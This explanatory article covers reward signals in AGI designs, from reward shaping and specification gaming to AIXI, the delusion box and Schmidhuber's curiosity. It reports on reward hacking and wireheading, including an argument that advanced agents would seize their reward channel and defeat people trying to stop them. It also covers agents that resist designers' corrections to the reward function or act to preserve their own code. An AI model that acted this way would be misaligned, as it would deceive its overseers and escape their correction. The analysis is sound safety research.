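# Reward signals in designs for artificial general intelligence

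## What a reward signal is, and how learning can get stuck

A reward signal is a number that a learning agent receives at each step and learns to maximize over time. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by trial and error. A signal for chess is easy to choose: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 the rest of the time. Choosing one is much harder for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn across the whole range of things people can do, because it has no single game to win. To keep learning when nobody has set it a task, it still needs some basic signal that rewards some activities more than others.

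Researchers have proposed very different reward signals. Some designs simply assume that the reward comes from outside the agent. Others use an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own observations and learning. A grounded reward comes from measured consequences in the environment, such as an exam result or a heart rate. Other designs give the agent drives, which are built-in needs whose satisfaction or frustration determines the reward. Most of this work aims at open-ended learning, which keeps producing new skills or knowledge with no final task. In most of it, an agent can find an easy way to keep its reward high and then stop learning.

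### The loop of observation, action and reward

The agent receives an observation, updates its internal summary of the situation (its state) and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, and the loop repeats. Murphy (2024) uses this loop to define the field's terms in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what their actions will lead to, and a value function (or critic), which estimates the future reward that a situation or plan will bring.

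"Future reward" needs a definition, since a reward now and a reward next year may not count equally. The usual choice is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The true value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit and 0 at every other step. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, reaching the exit in 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and reaching it in 17 steps is worth 0.84. An agent with accurate values therefore takes the shorter route. With γ = 0, the exit is worth nothing until the agent is one move away. With γ = 1, both routes are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one. As a rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/T suits an agent that expects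 to last about T steps, so 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

Reward and value are easy to mix up. Every step on the way to the exit has a reward of zero and a high value. The reward function is fixed in advance, and the agent learns the values from experience.

Much of the field also rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture whatever people mean by goals and purposes. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by those terms. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) points to formal work suggesting that no reward function can express certain desirable rankings of policies.

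### What the designer wants, what the designer writes, what the agent learns

Even if a suitable reward function exists, somebody still has to write it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one, but in code they are the same, because the penalty triggers only when somebody detects the lie. Zhou and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. This is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose.

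The obvious advice would be to write down exactly what the designer wants and use that as the reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can be bad advice. They keep two functions apart. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life by the designer's own standard. A reward function r is what the agent learns from, step by step. The best reward function is then whichever one leads to the fittest lives:

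r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

where h is the history that results when an agent with reward r lives in an environment drawn at random from some set. The set of candidates for r includes the fitness measure itself, so r* can never do worse than fitness on average. The open question is whether it does better.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, chosen at random. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird learns a world model as it goes and plans perfectly with it, but the model treats the current observation as the full state of the world, so it leaves out where the bird has already looked.

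The researchers searched over rewards with two ingredients. One pays for eating. The other pays 1 − 1/c for an action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state, so it favours whatever the bird has not done recently. They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on what is not recent | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
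|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's own measure | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than a bird with no reward at all. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, and its planner trusted the model, so the bird stopped searching. The best reward overcame this by making the bird patrol. The gap depends a lot on how this bird was built. A planner that remembered which corridors it had just checked would need the patrol bonus much less, and Singh and colleagues describe intrinsic rewards as largely a way to compensate for an agent's limitations. But every real agent has limitations, and an AGI in an open world would have many.

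A trained agent acts on its learned values, which can differ from the reward. In another experiment by the same researchers, two boxes of food stayed in two corners of a 6 × 6 grid for the agent's whole life. The reward did not depend on where the boxes stood, but the agent learned to value particular corners. If someone had moved the boxes late in its life, the old values would have kept sending it to an empty corner, at least until new experience corrected them. This is a mild case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the learned value function departs from the true reward in situations unlike those in training. Changing the reward function would not help, because it was already correct.

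### Ways of getting stuck

A pathological loop is a pattern of behaviour that the reward signal keeps rewarding even though learning or useful work has stopped. It can overlap with specification gaming, but specification gaming can also happen just once, as when a robot hides a single mess to earn its reward.

Circling, in which an agent collects the same bonus over and over, is the way of getting stuck that has the best theory, and it is discussed in full below. Fixation on noise happens when an agent earns reward for surprise and finds something random, which never stops being surprising. Fixation on an easy toy happens when something simple and responsive keeps giving reward. In the box experiment, some reward functions led the agent to keep both boxes open more of the time than the best one did, but left it too busy to eat. An agent that minimises a penalty may become inactive if doing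 nothing has the lowest penalty. Wireheading means raising the reward by taking over the channel or code that produces it. An agent that grades its own work can settle on answers that it always marks as right, even when they are wrong.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Circling usually starts when a designer tries to help an agent learn by adding small bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Designers do this because the reward in many tasks is zero almost everywhere, so an agent that learns by trial and error may wander for a very long time before it gets any feedback.

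In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent both to keep a bicycle upright and to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal, but heading the other way cost it nothing. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is outside a circle of radius r, the bicycle gets 2r closer to it during one part of each lap and 2r farther away during the rest. On every lap, the agent was therefore rewarded for getting 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal and was not punished for riding away again.

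Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple example of the problem. A row of states leads to a goal worth 100, each ordinary step earns −1, and there is no discounting. If every step to the right also earns a bonus of 3, one step right and one step back left earns (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1. The agent can repeat this pair of steps indefinitely, so with enough repetitions it earns more than the goal's reward, however large that reward is.

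Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the cure in 1999. Give every state s a potential Φ(s), a number of the designer's choosing that is higher for more promising states, and make the bonus for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1 this is just the rise in potential. Let the agent go round any closed path s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ → s₁ and add up the bonuses:

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0

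Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. Circling therefore earns no net bonus, whatever the path and whatever potentials the designer picked. In Klassen's row of states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to the reward for a step right, but now they also subtract 3 for a step left. The round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

The theorem is stronger than this sum. Adding F to a reward function does not change the set of optimal policies. The proof uses Q*(s, a), the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. Q*(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best return from the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for the reward with the bonus included, and its solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state,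 the top-ranked action stays the same. For γ = 1, the proof also requires an end state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must reach that state with certainty. The second condition excludes endless circling by assumption, which is one reason to look at the closed path directly.

With γ below 1, the bonuses over a lap no longer sum to zero. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent stands still at a state with potential −10. It receives a bonus of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. The theorem still holds, because standing still forever collects a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and walking to a goal with potential 0 collects the same total in bonuses by any route, plus the goal's own reward. Early in learning, however, the agent's value estimates don't yet reflect this. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends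 on the agent's initial value estimates and on the external rewards. They derive a simple shift of the potential that makes the bonus more useful without changing how the potential ranks states.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. According to *Reward Shaping*, this means that only added bonuses of the potential form preserve the optimal policies, given a technical assumption about the environment's transitions. The bicycle example and the theorem are still the standard illustration of the problem and its remedy, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) presents them that way.

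A potential-based bonus would not have helped the worm-eating bird, however. For an agent that keeps its values in a table, the bonus is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ, and experience gradually overwrites those starting estimates. Singh and colleagues point out that such a bonus fades with learning and does not change which policy is best. The best policy under the bird's flawed model was a bad one, so the bird needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently.

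That seems to me​an awkward trade for open-ended learning.

A bonus with the theorem's guarantee can neither create a loop nor keep an agent exploring, whereas a lasting bonus can do both. The bird's best reward is an example. If the bird repeats each action about every twenty steps, patrolling gives a reward of about 0.989 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.94 per step, while a worm adds only 0.147. If there were no worms, the bird would still patrol the empty corridors for the rest of its life, for nearly as much reward. Patrolling is useful exploration when there are worms to find and a pathological loop when there are none, but it earns the same bonus in both cases.

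### Self-monitoring, and a building with four rooms

One possible safeguard is self-monitoring, any process by which an agent observes and changes its own learning, reasoning or motivation. The bird does only part of this. It records its recent actions, and its reward depends on that record, but it cannot notice that patrolling has stopped producing worms and lower the weight on patrolling. A more complete self-monitor would also track what it had recently learned from each source of reward, and lower the weight on any source from which it had learned nothing.

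An imaginary building makes it easier to compare designs. It has four rooms, and the agent can walk between them.

- Room 1 has a screen that shows one of 256 random patterns at each step.
- Room 2 has a panel with 16 settings, whose effects are immediate and predictable.
- Room 3 is a workshop of graded puzzles, and this is where the designer wants the agent. At first the agent can bring about only 4 distinguishable results there. Each solved puzzle pays 1 unit of reward, and the agent can solve at best one every ten steps.
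- Room 4 has a terminal that sets the reward to its maximum of 1 at every step.

The screen is a trap for an agent that seeks surprise, and the panel is a trap for one that seeks easy effects. The terminal is a trap for any agent that simply maximises its reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the workshop at top speed has a value of about 9.6. An agent can become inactive in any room, and the self-judging loop would appear in Room 3 if the agent marked its own puzzles.

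A careless bonus for entering the workshop can make the agent circle. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 each time it enters Room 3, and stepping out and back in takes two steps. Going in and out then earns 0.25 per step, compared with 0.1 for solving puzzles as fast as possible. If the designer instead gives Room 3 a potential of 0.5 and every other room a potential of 0, with γ = 1, the agent gains 0.5 when it enters and loses 0.5 when it leaves, so circling earns no net bonus.

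## AIXI: an external reward the agent can tamper with

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns to maximise reward in any environment that a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000. No computer can run it exactly, because it considers every possible program, but it is useful for theory. The worm-eating bird needed an odd reward because its model left out where it had already looked. Unlike the bird, AIXI remembers everything and plans without error, so any remaining failure must come from the reward signal or its initial beliefs.

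### The equation

AIXI lives through cycles numbered 1 to m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) defines the agent by its rule for choosing the action:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that turns the actions a₁…aₘ into the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

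The equation is easiest to read starting from the right-hand end. Each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves with each extra bit, so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This preference for short programs comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum as soon as they contradict something it has seen. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. Many later versions discount these rewards instead of fixing a last cycle m.

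AIXI plans by alternating maxima and sums. Suppose two cycles remain, and one of two buttons, each equally likely, will give a reward of 1 in the last cycle. AIXI can now either look behind a curtain, which gives no reward but shows which button it is, or take a coin that gives a reward of 0.4. If it looks, it can then press the right button, so its expected total reward is 0 + 1 = 1. If it takes the coin, it has to guess the button, so its expected total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. AIXI therefore looks. Its last action can depend on what it saw because the last maximum comes after the sum over what it might see in the first cycle. If AIXI had to fix both actions in advance, the expected total from looking would be only 0.5.

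Each program outputs rewards as well as observations, and nothing in the equation specifies what the designer meant to reward. AIXI therefore has to learn where reward comes from, just as it learns everything else. One program might output reward whenever the agent solves a puzzle, while another might do so whenever a certain memory cell holds a 1.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still earn more in a particular environment.

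### Exploration without a bonus

AIXI can explore without a bonus for curiosity. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of their own world, AIXI may explore for the value of information because it counts future reward as well as immediate reward.

How much AIXI explores depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time, and an untried lever gives either 1 every time, with probability p by AIXI's estimate, or always 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying with the first lever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Trying the second is worth 100 if it is good and 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 if it is not, since AIXI loses one step's reward and then goes back. AIXI therefore tries the second lever when 100p + 49.5(1 − p) > 50, or when p is above about 1%. With γ = 0, p would have to be above 50%.

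AIXI stops this kind of exploration once no untried option looks likely enough to be worth trying, so it would not patrol empty corridors for the rest of its life as the bird would. However, it may stop too early.

### A prior that can hold AIXI to one policy

AIXI's definition leaves one choice open, the universal Turing machine, which is the idealised computer that runs the programs. Program lengths depend on this machine much as they depend on the programming language. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) nevertheless presented AIXI as essentially uniquely defined, with no prior for the user to choose. The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it adds at most a constant number of errors, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter a great deal for an agent.

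They take any computable policy π and build an environment ν around it. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments, ξ. After the first departure from π, ν pays 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then give AIXI the prior

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number. This is still a legitimate universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. While AIXI follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same things, so nothing it sees can move weight from one to the other. The hell hypothesis keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε) for ever. On a scale where the best possible life is worth 1, any departure from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore sticks to π for as long as it expects more than ε from it. They call this a dogmatic prior.

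In the building with four rooms, let π be the policy of solving one puzzle every 50 steps and standing still in between. With γ = 0.99 this is worth about 1.5, against 9.6 for working at full speed. If ε = 0.01, AIXI expects less than 1 from any departure, so it dawdles for the rest of its life. This is a pathological loop that the reward did not cause. (The same prior would also keep AIXI away from the terminal.)

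In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the environment gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic AIXI can end up predicting only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Its predictions about its own policy still become accurate, so an agent that checked only its forecasts would not detect the problem. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself.

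Probably nobody would choose such a strange prior, but it is hard to say what makes a prior natural. Requiring the machine to be able to imitate a standard one with little extra code doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

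The other remedy is to add exploration, either by making the agent act optimistically or by giving it a separate exploration component. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp takes the second approach, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. However, BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference.

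### The delusion box

Better exploration would not make the reward trustworthy. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what AIXI-like agents would do if they could alter their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program, which the box applies to everything the agent observes next. At the start, the box changes nothing.

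Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but maximise different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | Total reward | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by observations, the sooner the better | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
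| Knowledge-seeking | The prior weight of the environments it has ruled out | Does not keep using it |

Let P be the probability that the reward-maximising agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P. Ignoring it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may do so at a lower P. If it expects an average reward of 0.1 per step without the box, this threshold is about 53%.

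The goal-seeking agent needs far less evidence because its score halves with each step of delay, which makes a shortcut very valuable. If honest work would take 20 steps and a convincing fake takes 5 observations, it uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻¹⁵, or about one in 33,000. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it would make many errors predicting the complicated real world and almost none predicting a stream from its own program.

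The knowledge-seeking agent's score is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all environments consistent with its history h, so the score rises as the agent rules environments out. Suppose 1,000 possible environments contain a delusion box, each with weight 0.0001, and one of them is the real one. If the agent feeds itself a stream from the box, all 1,000 hypotheses predict that stream, so it rules out none of them and ρ(h) cannot fall below 0.1. If the agent leaves its inputs alone, it can observe how the real environment differs from the other 999 and push ρ(h) down towards 0.0001. Using the box for long is a bad plan because it blocks the information the agent needs to raise its score. Ring and Orseau make this argument about an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

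They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI. The four rooms give a reason to doubt this. Each new pattern on the screen in Room 1 rules out all the programs that predicted one of the other 255, so ρ(h) keeps shrinking by a factor of about 256 per step. The panel and the workshop reduce it much less, so this agent would resist the terminal and then watch noise for ever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter dealt with this in 2013 in a version for random environments, which counts only information about which environment is the true one. This resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress.

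Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case where the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that gets no reward, a reward-maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. The box already gives the reward-maximiser the maximum reward, so the only remaining threat is being switched off. A pure survival agent can also stop exploring. If it believes that a certain action would briefly delete its program, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

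### AIXI in the four rooms

An AIXI agent with γ = 0.99 soon learns that the screen and the panel give no reward. The workshop is worth about 9.6 at the start of a puzzle, while the terminal is worth 100, or 97 from three steps away. Raising the reward for puzzles won't make the workshop worth as much as the terminal, since the terminal always gives the maximum reward.

AIXI doesn't need to be sure that the terminal works before trying it. Suppose a test takes seven steps: three to walk there, one to try the terminal and three to walk back. If the terminal fails, the agent still has 0.99⁷ × 9.6 = 8.9. Testing is therefore better than staying in the workshop if the terminal has more than about a 0.7% chance of working. If it works, AIXI stays in Room 4. AIXI has no self-monitoring that would detect a problem, because its forecasts are accurate and its reward is as high as it can be.

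### The argument that advanced agents would tamper

AIXI can't be built, so we might learn little about real machines from its behaviour in Room 4. But in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that any sufficiently advanced agent of a certain kind would do much the same. Cohen explained most of the paper's premises in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

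They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two world models fit everything the agent has seen so far. In the box model, reward is the number on the box. In the camera model, reward is the number that the camera sees. The argument then needs six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. An agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games could hardly do well otherwise.
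2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the box model.
4. Testing the two models against each other is cheap. The agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, which refutes the box model.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, lasting control over what the camera sees is probably achievable, unless some theoretical argument rules it out.
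6. An advanced agent can probably defeat less capable opponents, including people who want the camera back.

The danger comes from what the agent does to keep its camera covered. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and then eliminates anyone who might remove it. Some risk to the photograph always remains, such as a comet, so the agent can always spend more energy on reducing that risk, and people also need that energy for growing food and other things.

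Premise 3 depends most on the setting. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler model than one that includes a planet, a computer and a memory cell, so Cohen expects the premise to fail there. The premise is more plausible for an agent that has to understand cameras and computers anyway. Training examples in which someone covers the camera and marks the reward as false may not help much, because the camera model can fit them by becoming "the number that the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button for false rewards".

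We can use AIXI's weights to calculate how strong the bias would have to be. In the four rooms, testing the terminal was worthwhile if the probability that it works was above 0.7%, so AIXI will still test it when a world model in which it works is up to 7 bits longer than one in which it doesn't. With γ = 0.999999, the limit is about 20 bits, so agents that plan further ahead will investigate less plausible ways to tamper.

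Cohen accepts that some agents violate the premises. He has designed one that violates premise 2, and an agent that cares only about the next few rewards has little reason to give up reward to run a test. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the premises, unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

### The argument that reward only shapes the agent

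Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) rejects the assumption that a trained agent will aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing its task when it can have only one. AIXI fits this definition, and Turner grants that it would seize its reward, but the essay's argument is about agents that get their behaviour from training.

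A common training method, the policy gradient, shows what Turner has in mind. After each trial, the program changes the policy's internal parameters θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where a is an action that the agent took in state s, G is the return that followed and α is a small step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The return only determines how far θ moves. Nothing in this rule gives the agent a representation of reward, let alone a wish for more of it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

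Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations the robot was running at the time, which were probably about rubbish and bins. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. Pressing it would strengthen the habit of pressing it, but the robot has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to want that habit. If it has come to value clean floors, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about the button and leave the floors dirty. Turner thinks people mostly avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons.

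Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a tidy room. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more directly about other things. Some theorems guarantee an optimal policy in the long run, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon die.

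In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a world model, so the two arguments conflict less than their titles suggest. Cohen's argument applies to agents that learn a model of where reward comes from and choose plans by the reward it predicts, while Turner's applies to agents that act on habits strengthened by past rewards. In the four rooms, a policy-gradient agent that had trained only in the workshop might walk past the terminal. But if it entered Room 4 by chance early in training, every step there would strengthen the habit of staying. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

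Many realistic agents fall somewhere in between. A planner that uses a learned value function will pursue whatever that function scores highly, which may be puzzles, the reward signal or something correlated with both. The hardest case for Turner is Cohen's series of video games. When every game rewards something different, the one habit that helps in all of them is finding out what is rewarded and doing more of it. Turner concedes that a broad mix of tasks may strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, but points out that it strengthens the rewarded activities just as much. The essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model, a question on which experiments on tampering now provide some evidence.

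### Judging the future by the present reward function

For agents that do plan for reward, there is a repair. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. An ordinary planner asks how much reward it will receive. If it changes its reward function along the way, it counts what the new function will pay:

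maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ Rₜ(sₜ)

Here Rₜ is the function that will be in force at step t and sₜ is the state at that step. The repaired agent scores every future state with the function it has now:

maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ R₀(sₜ)

Suppose the building's terminal rewrites the reward function so that it always returns 1. The ordinary planner values a walk to Room 4 at 97. The repaired agent uses its present function, which rewards only solved puzzles, and predicts that it would solve none at the terminal. It values that plan at 0 and the workshop at 9.6, so it stays. It can predict that its future self would receive the maximum reward at the terminal, but it doesn't count that reward when valuing the plan. Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter had worked out the same principle in 2016 for agents that can rewrite their own goals.

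The repair deals with changes to the reward function, but the agent can also corrupt the function's input. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a separate problem. If R₀ gives reward for the sight of a solved puzzle, the agent can get that reward by looking at a photograph of one, and the present function rates the photograph as highly as the future function does. The delusion box works in the same way.

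A natural answer is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it sees. An agent that glues a photograph of a solved puzzle to its camera still knows that the real puzzle is unsolved. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, by Bill Hibbard, proposes a reward of this kind. Such a reward requires an accurate world model, but Hibbard argues that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. The designer also has to find what represents "solved puzzle" in a model the agent built, which is much harder than reading a number from a camera.

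The repair can also make an agent harder to correct. Suppose the designer notices that the reward function gives too much reward for easy puzzles and wants to change it. The present function assigns a lower value to a future spent on hard puzzles, so an agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its present function would stay in force. This variant has no reason to prevent the correction or to help with it. Neither version fixes a reward function that was wrong from the start, so the agent will keep acting on the mistake.

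### Other utilities and agents that model themselves

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI so that it no longer needs a reward signal. The designer instead chooses a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter are interested in this partly because AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it.

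The utility must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can change it only slightly. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that always took the better option would never press. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility, and their framework includes the knowledge-seeking agents as a special case.

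Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide what to do when some of AIXI's programs stop producing predictions, so that its probabilities add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action has an even chance of giving 2 or ending the interaction. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If all the rewards were negative, an agent using this interpretation would prefer to die early. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance and planning for the worst case. For non-negative rewards that include 0, this gives the same values as the death interpretation.

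Letting designers choose the utility function does not solve the delusion box problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose utility was defined over observations, used the box more readily than the reward-maximiser did. Designers can specify a better goal in the new framework, but they still have to find one that faked observations can't satisfy.

AIXI also does not model itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but never suspects that the game could affect the player. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that its actions might damage or rewrite the computer it runs on.

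The most direct fix is to let one set of programs explain both the agent's actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI, and they show that its predictions can fail even in a world where each input repeats the agent's last action. The proof needs a specially chosen sequence of actions that the agent might never produce, so it is still unknown how badly joint AIXI would behave in practice. When they rescale its probabilities to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict deterministic environments.

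Self-AIXI, from an earlier paper, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own later actions. Reflective AIXI can reason about machines as powerful as itself, using a hypothetical device that answers questions about what such machines will do. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach and note that a computer could approximate it ever more closely, given unlimited time. They do not know how it would handle self-improvement.

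Giving an agent a model of itself is a first step towards self-monitoring, but it doesn't change the agent's goal. If reflective AIXI maximised an external reward in the four rooms, it would still prefer the terminal, and it would also understand that someone could switch off its computer.

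## Schmidhuber's curiosity: reward for learning progress

AIXI ends up at the terminal because its reward arrives through a channel it can control. Since 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on a reward that an agent computes from its own learning. The agent keeps a predictor of its observations and receives reward when the predictor improves. This reward requires no task or outside judge, and the agent stops getting it from anything it has fully learned.

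### From surprise to progress

Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded surprise. A neural network predicted the agent's next observation, and the reward was proportional to the network's error. As Schmidhuber (2008) explains in *Driven by Compression Progress*, this design assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. In 1991 he dropped the assumption and rewarded the predictor's improvement instead of its error.

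Later versions measure improvement by compression. A predictor can also compress, because it can give short codes to likely observations and long codes to unlikely ones. An observation with predicted probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so an even chance costs 1 bit and a chance of 1 in 256 costs 8. Let C(q, h) be the number of bits that a compressor q needs to encode the agent's whole history h. When learning turns the old compressor into a new one, the agent receives

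r = C(q_old, h) − C(q_new, h)

Suppose a lamp has gone on and off in strict alternation for 100 steps. A compressor that treats each step as a coin flip needs 100 bits. If the agent discovers the rule, its compressor may need only 12 bits, enough to state the rule and the number of steps. The agent's reward is the number of bits saved, 100 − 12 = 88. The lamp then alternates for another 100 steps, but the compressor already has the rule and doesn't change, so the reward is 0.

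Both compressors must encode the same history, or the agent would lose reward just for seeing more. For example, 100 random patterns from the screen in Room 1 take 800 bits to encode and 101 take 808, so each new pattern would count as a loss of 8 bits.

AIXI explores without any such bonus. Schmidhuber builds one in because real agents have limited computing power and may see external rewards very rarely, so they could take far too long to work out for themselves that curiosity is useful. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent.

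### The noisy TV problem

Researchers call fixation on noise the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television showing static.

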